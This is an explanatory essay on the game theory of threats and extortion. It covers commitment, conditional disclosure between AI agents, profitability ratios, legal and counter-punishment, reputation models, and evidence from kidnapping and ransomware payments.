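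Slantchev's *On the Proper Use of Game-Theoretic Models in Conflict Studies* (2017) describes his and Ahmer Tarar's reply to Fey and Ramsay, who had assumed that war requires both sides to agree to fight, and that either side can choose a settlement whose terms do not depend on how the players behave. Unlike a trader, who can walk away from a bad offer, a state cannot avoid a war if its rival attacks. Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right, and their point applies even more clearly to threats, because Alice does not need Bob's agreement to press the button.

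In later work, Fey and Ramsay allowed either side to reject a settlement and go to war. They found that a settlement can guarantee peace if and only if war is costly enough. Such a settlement has to give each side at least what the strongest version of that side would expect from fighting.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Equally matched armies each win half the time, and a strong army beats a weak one 90% of the time. A strong country that doesn't know its rival's strength therefore expects to win 70% of the time. If war costs each side 10, a strong country expects 60 from fighting, and no settlement can give 60 to both. Giving strong countries more does not work, because weak ones would claim to be strong. If war costs each side 25, a strong country expects only 45 from fighting, so an equal split keeps the peace. An equal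 split fails once the cost falls below 20 each, because a strong country then expects more than 50 from fighting.

This result assumes that both sides know the costs of war and agree on how strength affects the odds. If they also disagree about these things, they may first have to bargain over whose estimates to use.

### What verified disclosure can do

If the person with the hidden money could prove how little he had at risk, Alice would lower her demand and he would pay. People with more at risk would have nothing helpful to show her, but she would infer from their silence that they had more to lose. Economists call this unravelling, in which people who can prove something favourable do so, and others infer that those who stay silent have less favourable information.

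Unravelling can fail if the proof also reveals information that a rival could exploit. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from Slantchev and Tarar, a country could prove its army's strength by admitting its rival's inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point. The rival would not risk a sneak attack without knowing where the weak point is, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain from a successful attack. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if the rival thinks the country is probably weak, they go to war.

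DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side uses a device that reveals its private information only if the other side's device would do the same and would also keep to an agreed course of action. The strong country can then admit inspectors whose government has already bound itself not to exploit what they find. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, an efficient outcome is always available in equilibrium, even when the players start with private information. (An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.)

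They also show how computer programs could do this without checking for identical code. Each program simulates the others and cooperates if they would cooperate with it. To keep the simulations from running forever, the programs occasionally cooperate without checking. This makes them slightly exploitable, but if they cooperate without checking 1% of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

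In practice, each side would have to prove that the code it has shared is the code that controls its behaviour. Sharing code could also expose one side's secrets before the other has revealed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment, where the copies can inspect each other but report only what both devices allow. Even so, AI systems trained separately by different developers may not be able to understand each other's commitments.

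*Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, also by DiGiovanni and Clifton, sorts the ways rational agents can fail to cooperate into inability to commit, private information and miscoordination. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* adds preferences that favour conflict to this list.

| Cause of conflict | Example | What conditional devices can do |
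|---|---|---|
| Inability to commit | Both players betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma | Conditional commitment makes cooperation an equilibrium |
| Private information | A target cannot prove how little it would lose | Conditional disclosure, together with commitment, makes an efficient outcome an equilibrium |
| Miscoordination | Both drivers in Chicken expect the other to swerve | They do not determine which equilibrium the players choose |
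| Preferences that favour conflict | A threatener enjoys harming the target | They do not remove the preference |

The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that agents may not adopt these devices in time. Early competition between AI systems could make adopting them risky, and verifying another agent's commitments may take too much computation.

If Alice were going to press the button because she had misjudged how much Bob stood to lose, verified disclosure would prevent it. It would not prevent a clash if both knew all the facts but had already committed themselves to incompatible policies. It would also give her no reason to refrain from threatening him, since successful extortion destroys nothing and so counts as an efficient outcome. If he had to prove exactly what he stood to lose, she would know how much more she could demand.

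## How payoffs and punishment make threats unprofitable

Alice may also refrain from threatening Bob because a threat would lose her money on average, as it can when pressing the button costs her $5,000 rather than $500.

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann proposes three ratios for judging how attractive a threat is. They use the payoffs from the three-step game:

- **r₁ = (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁)** is what the threatener gains if the target pays, divided by what she loses by carrying out the threat.
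- **r₂ = (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂)** is what the target loses by paying, divided by the further loss if the threatener carries out the threat instead.
- **t = (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁)** is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener.

For Alice and Bob, r₁ is 2, r₂ is about 0.11 and t is 20. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r₁ and t are above 1 and r₂ is below 1, so Alice's threat meets all three conditions.

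### Testing the heuristic

If Alice has committed herself to pressing the button, her threat is worth making only if *q*, the chance that Bob gives in, is above k / (g + k), where *g* is still her gain if he pays and *k* her cost of pressing. In terms of the ratios, this is

q > 1 / (1 + r₁).

Alice therefore needs a chance of payment above one third. Bob's threshold is Ellsberg's, which in terms of the ratios is r₂ / (1 + r₂), or 10%.

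| Case | r₁ | r₂ | t | Chance of payment the threatener needs | Chance of harm at which the target should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original threat | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 33% | 10% |
| Pressing costs Alice $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 | 83% | 10% |
| Alice demands $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 5% | 90% |
| Mechanical blackmail | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

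The first two conditions of the heuristic amount to requiring that both percentages be below 50%, but 50% is not a meaningful threshold. A threat's profitability depends on whether the real chances are higher than the ones in the table. Mechanical blackmail fails two of the heuristic's three conditions, yet the blackmailer profits from every causal decision theorist she meets because she can predict that they will pay.

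Passing the tests is no guarantee of success either. If Alice can't commit herself, her threat extracts nothing, as Shavell and Spier showed.

The third condition is redundant when the demand is a simple transfer and we measure both sides' payoffs in dollars. In that case

t = r₁(1 + r₂) / r₂,

which is always more than 2 if r₁ is above 1 and r₂ is below 1. In other cases, t depends on how we compare Alice's utility with Bob's. We could multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten without changing any choice he would make. This would leave r₁ and r₂ as they were but make t ten times larger, so t can't tell us whether the threat will work.

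This leaves a rough guide for an outsider who has no idea how likely either side is to back down and so guesses about 50% for each. Baumann is also right that, other things being equal, a lower r₁ or a higher r₂ makes extortion harder.

### When a threat is worth making

These ratios leave out the cost of making the threat in the first place. Let *p* be the chance that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal, *m* the cost of setting it up, and *n* the expected punishment for making it (the size of the punishment multiplied by its probability). A threatener who cares only about her own expected payoff refrains from making the threat when

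qg < (1 − q)pk + m + n.

A bluffer never carries out the threat, so *p* is zero and only *m* and *n* can deter her. Both are zero in the three-step game, so she loses nothing by bluffing.

If Alice has committed herself and thinks Bob is 80% likely to pay, the threat is worth $700 to her. She will refrain if setting it up costs more than that. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) includes one such setup cost, the attacker's cost of infecting the victim's computers before demanding a ransom. Alice might also refrain because Bob is a good customer and threatening him would lose her more than $700 in future trade.

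Baumann mentions in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a high set-up cost may lead threateners to make bigger demands if it doesn't stop them altogether. With a set-up cost of $900, Alice would lose $200 on average by demanding $1,000. If Bob were just as likely to pay $2,000, she would make $600 on average by demanding that instead.

Carrying out a threat can even be profitable, as it was for the photographer with a buyer for his picture. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) considers an attacker who gains control of validators, the participants who put up deposits to help run the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker threatens to have them "slashed", meaning that the network takes part of their deposits for misconduct. The network may pay a reward to whoever reports the misconduct, so the attacker could profit from carrying out the threat.

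### Legal punishment

A legal penalty can deter Alice even if Bob is certain to pay. Suppose anyone who makes a threat has a 10% chance of being convicted, whatever the victim does. If Bob is 80% likely to pay, any penalty worse than losing $7,000 will deter her. If he is certain to pay, the threat is worth $1,000 to her, so the penalty has to exceed $10,000, or $9,000 if the court also makes her return his money.

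Punishing only those who carry out their threats is much less effective. A 10% chance of a $10,000 fine for pressing the button would raise Alice's cost of pressing from $500 to $1,500. She would then need a 60% chance of payment for the threat to be worthwhile, so she would still threaten Bob if he were 80% likely to pay. If he were certain to pay, the fine would make no difference.

One advantage of a penalty for pressing, though, is that it gives Alice a reason to hold back even after she has threatened Bob and he has refused. The penalty for making the threat no longer does so at that point, so there is a case for having both.

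Baumann thinks that making extortion a crime works reasonably well because most people are risk-averse. A risk-averse person minds a small chance of a severe punishment more than a certain but milder punishment that is equal on average. Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, adds that punishing blackmail also lets people act freely, without fearing that they will have to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing information secret.

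Selten's kidnapping model shows how punishment can affect the demand as well as the decision to make it. The kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger if the family offers less than he asked for. Let θ be the chance that he does so if they offer nothing, *W* the family's loss if the hostage dies, *z* the chance that the police catch him, and *X* his loss if they do. He stays at home when

θW / (1 + θ) < zX.

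Suppose θ is 25%, *W* is $5 million and *X* is $4 million. The left side is then $1 million, so the kidnapper won't attempt the kidnapping if the chance of capture is above 25%. If the chance of capture is zero, the largest ransom he can get is $1 million. At 20% he can get $1.25 million, because the family expects to recover the money if the police catch him. Better policing therefore raises the ransom until the chance of capture is high enough to deter him.

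In Iqbal and colleagues' model, a kidnapper's chance of capture depends on whether the hostage survives. They recommend that police concentrate on catching kidnappers who kill, partly because a kidnapper might otherwise do better by killing the hostage than by releasing them. Concentrating on these kidnappers also lowers the ransom if the family would suffer less knowing that the police had caught the killer.

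Making capture more likely for kidnappers who kill their hostages is a sensible way to protect hostages, but it may not be the best way to prevent kidnappings. Suppose a family whose hostage is killed loses $5 million if the killer goes free and $4 million if the police catch him, and the chance of capture starts at 20% whether the kidnapper kills or releases the hostage. Raising that chance to 80% for killers reduces the kidnapper's expected ransom by $120,000. Raising it to 25% for those who release their hostages costs him an extra $200,000 on average, because the family normally pays and he normally releases the hostage. The model also leaves out the possibility that fear of punishment would restrain his anger.

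### Counterthreats

Bob might be able to punish Alice himself. In Baumann's example, he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000 to press. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000 (assuming he can go into debt). Her r₁ falls from 2 to 0.4, so she needs about a 71% chance of payment, rather than 33%, for the threat to be profitable.

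The counterthreat also makes Bob slightly more willing to give in, because he has more to lose from a fight. His threshold falls from 10% to about 9.1%. If they fight, they lose a total of $13,500 instead of $10,500, so the counterthreat reduces the average damage only if it prevents more than about 22% of fights.

Bob's button has the same credibility problem as Alice's, because after she has ruined him, pressing it would cost him another $1,000 and recover none of his losses. Baumann suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. People's rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game gives this some support.

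A stronger policy would be for Bob to press the button whenever Alice threatens him, whether or not she carries out the threat. She can gain at most $1,000 by threatening him, so a certain loss of $2,000 would deter her even if she knew he would pay. But this policy requires an even firmer commitment, because if she threatened him anyway and he paid to keep his money safe, he would then have to spend another $1,000 to press the button and provoke her.

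### How large a threat to make

Baumann left open how threateners would choose the size of their threats. A larger threat frightens the target more, but carrying it out is usually worse for the threatener.

Suppose Bob is much richer than before, and Alice can destroy as much of his money as she likes, paying $1 for every $20 she destroys. She demands $1,000, but there is a 20% chance that he never sees her message. If he does see it, his chance of refusing is the demand divided by the harm she threatens, so he refuses half the time if she threatens to destroy $2,000.

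| Harm threatened | Chance that Bob pays | Alice's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 40% | $340 |
| $5,000 | 64% | $550 |
| $9,000 | 71% | $581 |
| $20,000 | 76% | $520 |

Alice does best by threatening about nine times what she demands. Beyond that, she gains less from the extra fear than she loses by carrying out the threat when her message doesn't arrive. If only 5% of her messages were lost, her best threat would be about $19,500, and if all of them arrived, a larger threat would always be better. The figures depend on how readily Bob refuses, but the example suggests that a threatener who makes fewer mistakes may choose to threaten greater harm. A penalty that rises with the harm threatened would encourage smaller threats.

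### Becoming a less attractive target

Bob can also make sure he has little that Alice wants. Baumann imagines that Bob has a PhD instead of money, and that Alice's button would annul it and erase his memory of it. She could hurt him badly, but he couldn't give her the PhD. She could still demand that he use it for her, so this protects him only if his work is useless to her too.

He could also hide what he cares about, so she can't find the most effective threat. But a threatener who misjudges her target may carry out a threat she would otherwise have softened, as with the man whose hidden savings led him to refuse.

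Shared values would protect Bob without a second button that could add to the damage. Suppose Alice minds each dollar that Bob loses as much as losing 20 cents herself. Pressing the button then costs her the equivalent of $2,500, the same as with his counterthreat, and his payment is worth only $800 to her. She needs about a 76% chance of payment for the threat to be worth making, but Bob is no more willing to give in.

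If other powerful agents share one's values, a threat against those values is more likely to hurt the threatener or provoke retaliation. Baumann considers this a weak argument for spreading one's values. Spreading them also makes an extortionist more likely to target them.

### Several targets

Bob would probably be safer if his $10,000 belonged to ten people with $1,000 each, as long as they acted together. Alice would have less to gain from each of them, and all ten might retaliate if she harmed one. If each acted alone, she might be able to use the same threat against all of them.

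Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005) explain in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* that a reward is used up once someone earns it, while a threat that succeeds can be used again on the next person. In one of their examples, a dictator with a single bullet controls six billion people because nobody wants to be the one who gets shot.

Suppose Alice can ruin only one of the ten, and demands $900 from each. She puts them in order and commits to ruining the first person who refuses. The first person would lose $1,000 by refusing, so he pays. The second knows this and pays too, and so on down the list. Alice collects $9,000, although she could destroy only $1,000.

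The order matters because if she chose her victim at random and all ten refused, each would face only a 10% chance of losing $1,000, which is much better than paying $900. Everyone refusing would then be an equilibrium, but so would everyone paying. The ten could also defeat the ordered list by agreeing that the first person will refuse and the others will compensate him, which would cost each of the ten $100. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest prove more generally that the effect disappears if the targets can cooperate and compensate one another.

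Splitting up may work better when the harm falls on something the targets share. If Alice threatens to destroy a collection that all ten value, each may hope that the others will pay enough to save it. She can demand that all ten pay, but if each is independently 95% likely to do so, the chance that they all will is only about 60%. Baumann is not confident that splitting up would help overall.

### Several threateners

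Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest also describe a criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90. The owner pays, and the next day a second criminal makes the same threat. If the owner pays again, he will have spent $180 to save a painting worth $100.

An owner who expects the second criminal should refuse the first. Baumann therefore doubts that "threat auctions", in which extortionists compete by making ever larger threats against the same person, would work very well. Refusing everyone becomes more attractive as the number of threateners grows. But if a target can't pay them all, some may carry out their threats.

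Evidence from real extortion suggests that the effect of rivalry depends on what the rivals compete for. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, studied illegal payments by truck drivers in Aceh, Indonesia, where police and soldiers ran checkpoints along the same roads. Their findings were consistent with double marginalisation, in which the people running each checkpoint charge too much because they ignore how their price reduces income at the others. One organisation running all the checkpoints would have a reason to charge less in total.

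In El Salvador, cooperation between extortionists had the opposite effect. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 50,000 payments that a distribution company made to gangs between 2012 and 2019. One gang generally collected payments in each area, but the gangs fought over territory. In March 2016 the two main gangs agreed to respect each other's boundaries, and the national homicide rate fell by nearly half.

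In areas where the gangs had competed, payments rose by 20% to 25% compared with areas that one gang already controlled. Brown and colleagues also found evidence that the gangs made more threats of violence after the pact. They argue that peace let the gangs spend less on fighting each other and more on collecting money. The company passed on much of the cost, and retail prices of medicines rose by 8%. Peace between groups that make threats can therefore be bad for the people they threaten, even when it saves many lives.

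### Who pays for protection

Most people would benefit from less extortion, but each would prefer that somebody else pay to prevent it. Suppose ten people each expect to lose $900 a year to extortionists, and a $3,000 patrol would prevent these losses. Together they would save $9,000, but no one would pay for the patrol alone to save $900. If they split the bill, each pays $300 and gains $600, but anyone who can avoid paying while the others still fund the patrol gains $900.

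Baumann expects the most vulnerable to contribute most, and those who are sure they will only ever make threats, never face them, to oppose the project. A government can secure contributions by taxing everyone. A private coalition has to find another way to make its members contribute, and to make them keep their promises to retaliate on each other's behalf when doing so requires a large sacrifice.

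Whom a coalition protects also depends on which threats its members oppose. If they only oppose threats against things they value themselves, a person with unusual values gets no help from them. A coalition that punishes all extortion, whatever is threatened, would protect that person too.

### Threatening to reward someone

An extortionist may not need the power to harm anyone directly. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* that a promise to pay somebody can serve as a threat. In their example, one player chooses a row and the other a column, with the row player's payoff listed first.

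| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Normally the row player chooses Bottom, the column player chooses Right, and each gets 10. An outsider then makes a binding threat to give the column player 3 for choosing Left unless the row player pays the outsider 2. If the row player refuses, Left becomes the column player's best choice and the row player gets only 6. He therefore pays the 2 and keeps 8.

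The outsider could demand anything below 4, the difference between 10 and 6. The promised reward must exceed 2, which is what the column player gives up by switching to Left. With a demand of 2 and a reward of 3, r₁ is about 0.67 and r₂ is 1, so Baumann's heuristic would predict failure. The threat still works because the outsider is bound to pay and both players know it.

For games with a single equilibrium both before and after the promised payment, this kind of extortion can succeed if and only if the payment would shift play to an equilibrium worse for the target. In games with two players and two choices each, this condition holds in 56.25% of cases if the players' rankings of the outcomes are random. In all of these cases, at least one player gets their best possible outcome before the payment is promised. Games in which both players do are the most vulnerable, because the outsider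 can extort either of them.

Real interactions are not random, so this does not mean that more than half of them are open to extortion. The rest are not necessarily safe either. The analysis leaves out the quarter of random games without exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. An extortionist who can punish the target directly can also succeed in any game, provided that the threat is binding and the punishment is worse than the fee.

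Targets can sometimes defend themselves with a promise of their own. In *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023), an outsider demands 3 from the row player in a slightly different game, and threatens to pay him 2 for choosing Top if he refuses. The payment would hurt him because the column player would respond by switching to Left, leaving him with 6 instead of the 7 he would have after meeting the demand. But if he refuses and promises the column player 2 for staying with Right, he ends up with 9, while the outsider loses 2 and would have done better to make no threat. A second outsider could also extort 2 from the first by threatening to offer the column player a similar reward.

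The same paper simulated players who learn by trial and error, gradually favouring whichever actions have given them the highest payoffs. Even without a counter-offer, the row player learned to refuse, because refusing did better on average against the column player's possible responses. He ended up with 6 rather than 7, but the outside extortionist lost 2, after backward induction would have led him to expect a profit of 3. The simulation covered one game with one set of starting conditions, so other learners might behave differently.

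## Repeated dealings, reputation and the evidence from ransom

If Alice plans to threaten twenty people, ruining the first one who refuses may be worth the $500 it costs her. She comes out ahead if it persuades just one other target to pay. The earlier backward induction argument that she has no reason to carry out a costly threat holds only if she will never threaten anyone else.

Bob can reason in the same way. If twenty people might threaten him, paying the first could encourage the other nineteen to threaten him too, so refusing might be better for him overall even if he suffers a large loss the first time. Repetition gives both sides a reason to be stubborn, and it doesn't by itself determine who gives in.

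### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Selten pointed out a problem with this reasoning. He imagined a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In one town after another, a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. A price war would hurt both sides, and the store does best if the competitor stays out. Intuitively, the store should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

But after the twentieth town the store has nobody left to scare, so it won't fight there, and the twentieth competitor enters. The nineteenth knows that a price war would not change what the twentieth does, so it enters as well. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every competitor enters and the store never fights. Selten found it hard to believe that a sensible store would act this way, and the problem became known as the chain-store paradox.

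Alice's threats have the same structure, with paying in place of staying out, so all twenty of her targets refuse. The same reasoning works against Bob if he faces a known number of threateners who are all certain to carry out their threats. He would pay the last one, so refusing the earlier ones would gain him nothing.

### How a little doubt creates a reputation

Kreps and Wilson showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) that the paradox depends on everyone being certain about the store's payoffs. They added a small chance that the store is of a type that gains from fighting.

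Suppose Alice has two targets, first Bob and then Carol, who have the same amount to lose. Both think there is a 2% chance that Alice is vindictive and would enjoy ruining anyone who refused, and a 98% chance that she cares only about money. If Alice cares only about money, she would never press the button on her last target, so Carol pays only if she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that Alice is vindictive.

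If Bob refuses, a money-minded Alice can't be expected always to press or always to hold back. If she always pressed, Carol would learn nothing from it and would refuse, so Alice would waste $500. If she never pressed, Carol would take pressing as proof that Alice was vindictive, so it would be worth spending $500 to make Carol pay $1,000. In equilibrium, a money-minded Alice presses about 18% of the time. Adding the 2% chance that she is vindictive brings the total chance of pressing to 20%. If Alice does press, Carol now thinks there is a 2-in-20 chance that she is vindictive, which is exactly Carol's threshold. Carol then pays half the time, so Alice recovers her $500 on average.

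Bob therefore faces a 20% chance of ruin, twice his threshold, so he pays. He would refuse only if the chance that Alice was vindictive were below 1%.

In general, let β (beta) be the target's critical risk and *n* the number of targets left, including this one. The target pays if the chance that the threatener is vindictive is greater than

βⁿ.

The power comes from bluffing. With *n* targets left, a money-minded threatener can bluff often enough to raise the total chance of harm to *p*/βⁿ⁻¹, capped at 1, where *p* is the chance that she is vindictive. The target pays if the total chance of harm is above β.

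| Case | Critical risk | 1 target left | 2 left | 3 left | 10 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands $1,000 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Kreps and Wilson's example | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 35% |

In Kreps and Wilson's example, a one-in-ten chance that the store enjoys fighting keeps competitors out until only three are left, and a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps them out while at least ten remain. The store may never have to fight, because the competitors can work out that it would.

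The result holds with even less doubt. If every target knew that Alice cares only about money but wasn't sure that the others knew it, she could still profit from ruining one of them.

It requires Alice to care about the future. If she values each encounter less than a third as much as the one before, she backs down at the first refusal. It also requires that targets can see what happened to earlier ones. Her reputation is fragile, because backing down once reveals that she isn't vindictive, and every later target then refuses. Kreps and Wilson admitted that this fragility is part of what makes the reputation so powerful.

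Their more serious worry was that a theorist could get almost any outcome from a long game by choosing the right small doubt. If targets suspected that Alice might be secretly kind rather than vindictive, the results could be quite different, and we can't tell from game theory which suspicion people will have.

### Patient players and short-lived opponents

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1989) partly answered this worry in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. They considered a patient player who meets a long series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. If the opponents think there is any chance that the player is a type that always takes a particular action, then in every Nash equilibrium she gets at least about as much as she would by publicly committing to that action. This holds whatever other types the opponents think possible.

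The proof depends on how fast people learn. A target refuses Alice only if he thinks there is at most a 10% chance that she will press. If she then presses, her action was unlikely enough that anyone watching must become at least ten times as confident that she is the type who always does. If their confidence starts at one in a thousand, this can happen at most three times. So if Alice always presses, she will meet at most three refusals, which will barely reduce her total payoff if she is patient and has hundreds of targets.

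The same theorem shows that a patient Bob can build a reputation for refusing, but this will probably cost him far more. A committed threatener needs more than a one-third chance of payment, so she threatens him only if she thinks he is less than two-thirds likely to refuse. Each refusal then raises onlookers' estimate of the probability that he never pays by at least half. If that estimate starts at one in a thousand, he might have to refuse 17 threats before people stop threatening him. If every threatener followed through, those refusals would cost him $170,000, as much as paying 170 demands.

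### When both sides have a reputation to build

Kreps and Wilson also studied a single competitor who can challenge the store repeatedly and who may be the type that enters even when a price war is certain. They compared the result to Chicken. In each round, each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other is about to give in, and the longer the fight lasts, the more each suspects that the other never will.

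Suppose Bob earns a fresh $10,000 every month and Alice can threaten it every month. As before, let *D* be the demand, *H* the harm and *k* the cost of carrying out the threat. Let *u* be the chance that Alice is vindictive and *w* the chance that Bob is the type who never pays. In the version of the model with very many quick rounds, their reputations are evenly matched when

u = w^((H − D) / k).

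For Alice and Bob, the exponent is $9,000 / $500, or 18. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Alice is vindictive, Bob needs a 68% chance of being someone who never pays to match her. If his reputation is much weaker than that, he will probably give in at the start. Each round of fighting costs Bob much more than it costs Alice, so it is worth continuing only if she seems very likely to stop soon. When she doesn't stop, he quickly concludes that she is vindictive. If she demands $9,000 instead, the exponent falls to 2 and he needs only about a 3% chance.

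Powerful states' threats often fail, which is odd if they have this advantage. Todd Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) argues that weak states resist strong ones partly because they fear further demands. A state strong enough to take a province today can demand another next year, and giving in would suggest that the weak state will give in again. The strong state could compensate by demanding less, but it has little reason to do so if it expects an easy victory.

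Slantchev suggests that wealthy and powerful countries may have to mobilise far more force than the issue seems to deserve before anyone believes their threats. He compares this to shooting flies with an elephant gun, and thinks it may be prudent.

### Who is watching

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* sorts threats by the number of threateners and targets.

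With one threatener and one target, as in the Cold War, all that matters is how credible the two sides are to each other, and Armstrong sees no best way to behave. With one threatener and many targets, extortion is hard to resist. The threatener may even want one target to refuse, so that it can punish that target as an example and get the rest to comply fully. With many threateners and one target, the target has the advantage. It has good reason to refuse because giving in would encourage the other threateners, and no threatener gains much from punishing it because there are no other targets to impress. With many of both, several patterns of behaviour can be stable, and a threatener may attack or hold back for reasons that have little to do with the particular target.

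When there are many targets, even a perfectly visible refusal policy protects one of them only if the threatener has nothing to gain from making an example of him. Suppose Alice knows that Bob will never pay, but nineteen other people are watching. Ruining Bob costs her $500, which is worth it if it makes each of the others 2.7 percentage points more likely to pay her $1,000.

Armstrong contrasts extortion with threats to walk away from a deal. People will stop offering deals to a trader known for wrecking them, whereas an extortionist's targets cannot refuse to deal with him.

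Armstrong thought that refusing to negotiate with terrorists had served governments fairly well, which fits the case where one target faces many threateners. The evidence on whether the policy has worked is less clear.

### Does refusing deter kidnappers?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied kidnappings in three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They used a statistical model to estimate the underlying rate of kidnappings and the dates when it changed. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

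These effects are large, but governments were not randomly assigned to make concessions. A group strong enough to win concessions may also be strong enough to kidnap more people, whatever earlier governments paid. The United States, which officially makes no concessions, had more victims after 2001 than any other country. Sandler argued that it would have had many more if it had paid.

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at RAND, was more sceptical. In a talk that The Times of Israel reported in 2014, he called the evidence that a no-concessions policy deters kidnappers "meager and unconvincing". He thought destroying the groups responsible was the most effective way to reduce kidnappings. RAND researchers had also found that kidnappers most often made their demands of foreign governments, so Washington's policy may not have mattered much to them.

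The American policy hardened in 1973, when members of the Palestinian group Black September killed two American diplomats and a Belgian in Khartoum. In the years that followed, kidnappings in Latin America and embassy takeovers both declined, and HSToday notes that this strengthened the belief that the policy worked. But Latin American governments had destroyed many of the groups behind the kidnappings, often brutally, and embassies had become heavily fortified.

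The two views can be reconciled. Paying can encourage more kidnappings even if refusing to pay doesn't stop them, because some kidnappers want publicity or have demands that somebody else can meet. Jenkins himself thought there were very sound reasons to refuse, including that ransoms pay for further attacks and that releasing prisoners undermines the courts.

### Ransomware payments and attacks

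Ransomware gangs break into computer networks and demand money to unlock files they have encrypted, to keep stolen data private, or both. They make thousands of threats a year, so they seem to offer a much larger test.

A growing share of ransomware victims seems to be refusing to pay, apparently without deterring attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The share of victims who paid fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, while the number of victims rose by half. Total payments fell by 8%, to $820 million.

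Total ransomware payments may not have fallen in 2025. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026), Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024, then raised this to $892 million as it identified more payments. The early count for 2025 is 8% below the revised 2024 figure but slightly above the first one.

Attacks continued to rise in 2026. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that 117 gangs listed 2,830 victims on their leak sites between July and September, a record for one quarter. Gangs use these sites to name victims and publish stolen data.

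It is harder to say how many victims pay, because each estimate covers different victims. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, publishes figures from its own cases, most recently in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Sophos (2026) gives a figure for victims whose data attackers had encrypted. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) describes figures from the security company Proofpoint. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) covers only victims whose decisions became public.

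| Victims counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|
| Publicly known decisions, January to August 2026 | Just under 9% |
| Coveware's cases, July to September 2026 | Just over 20% |
| Chainalysis's estimate for 2025 | 28% or 29% |
| Victims with encrypted data, Sophos 2026 | 48% |
| Extorted organisations worldwide, Proofpoint 2026 | 54% |

Victims who pay often keep quiet about it, so the public figure is probably much too low. The Sophos figure has averaged about 50% over four years, which suggests that victims whose files are locked are about as willing to pay as they used to be. The fall elsewhere may be partly because gangs now steal data without encrypting anything, which gives them less leverage. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that only 15% of victims of data theft alone paid.

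The attack counts have a similar problem. Many come from leak sites, where a victim who pays quickly may never appear. If gangs listed only the victims who refused to pay, a fall in the payment rate from 63% to 29% would nearly double the number of listings even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

### Why refusal has not stopped the attacks

Gangs often can't see a victim's policy on paying ransoms before they attack. Check Point, the security company that counted the 2,830 victims, found that gangs chose most of them because they were accessible. An unannounced policy of never paying can't deter an attack of that kind.

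A gang can also make money even if nearly every victim refuses to pay. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures in The Record, and the median ransom in 2025 was about $59,560. Ignoring other costs, a gang would break even if fewer than one victim in a hundred paid. Carrying out the threat to publish stolen data costs almost nothing.

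Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows the gang CL0P through five campaigns. In each, the gang exploited a previously unknown flaw in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once. Coveware estimates that about 25% of more than 100 victims paid in 2021, and about 20% of 100 to 150 victims in early 2023. Later that year the rate fell to about 2.5%, but there were 2,000 to 3,000 victims, so 50 to 75 of them paid, probably more than in either earlier campaign. Coveware recorded no payments in the fourth campaign, in 2024. In the fifth, in 2025, victims' willingness to engage was among the lowest of any CL0P campaign.

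The gang may have hoped for one large payment, or it may have been slow to learn. Coveware expects such gangs to go back to encrypting files, which puts more pressure on victims. If they do, refusals to pay will have changed the kind of threat they make but not ended the threats.

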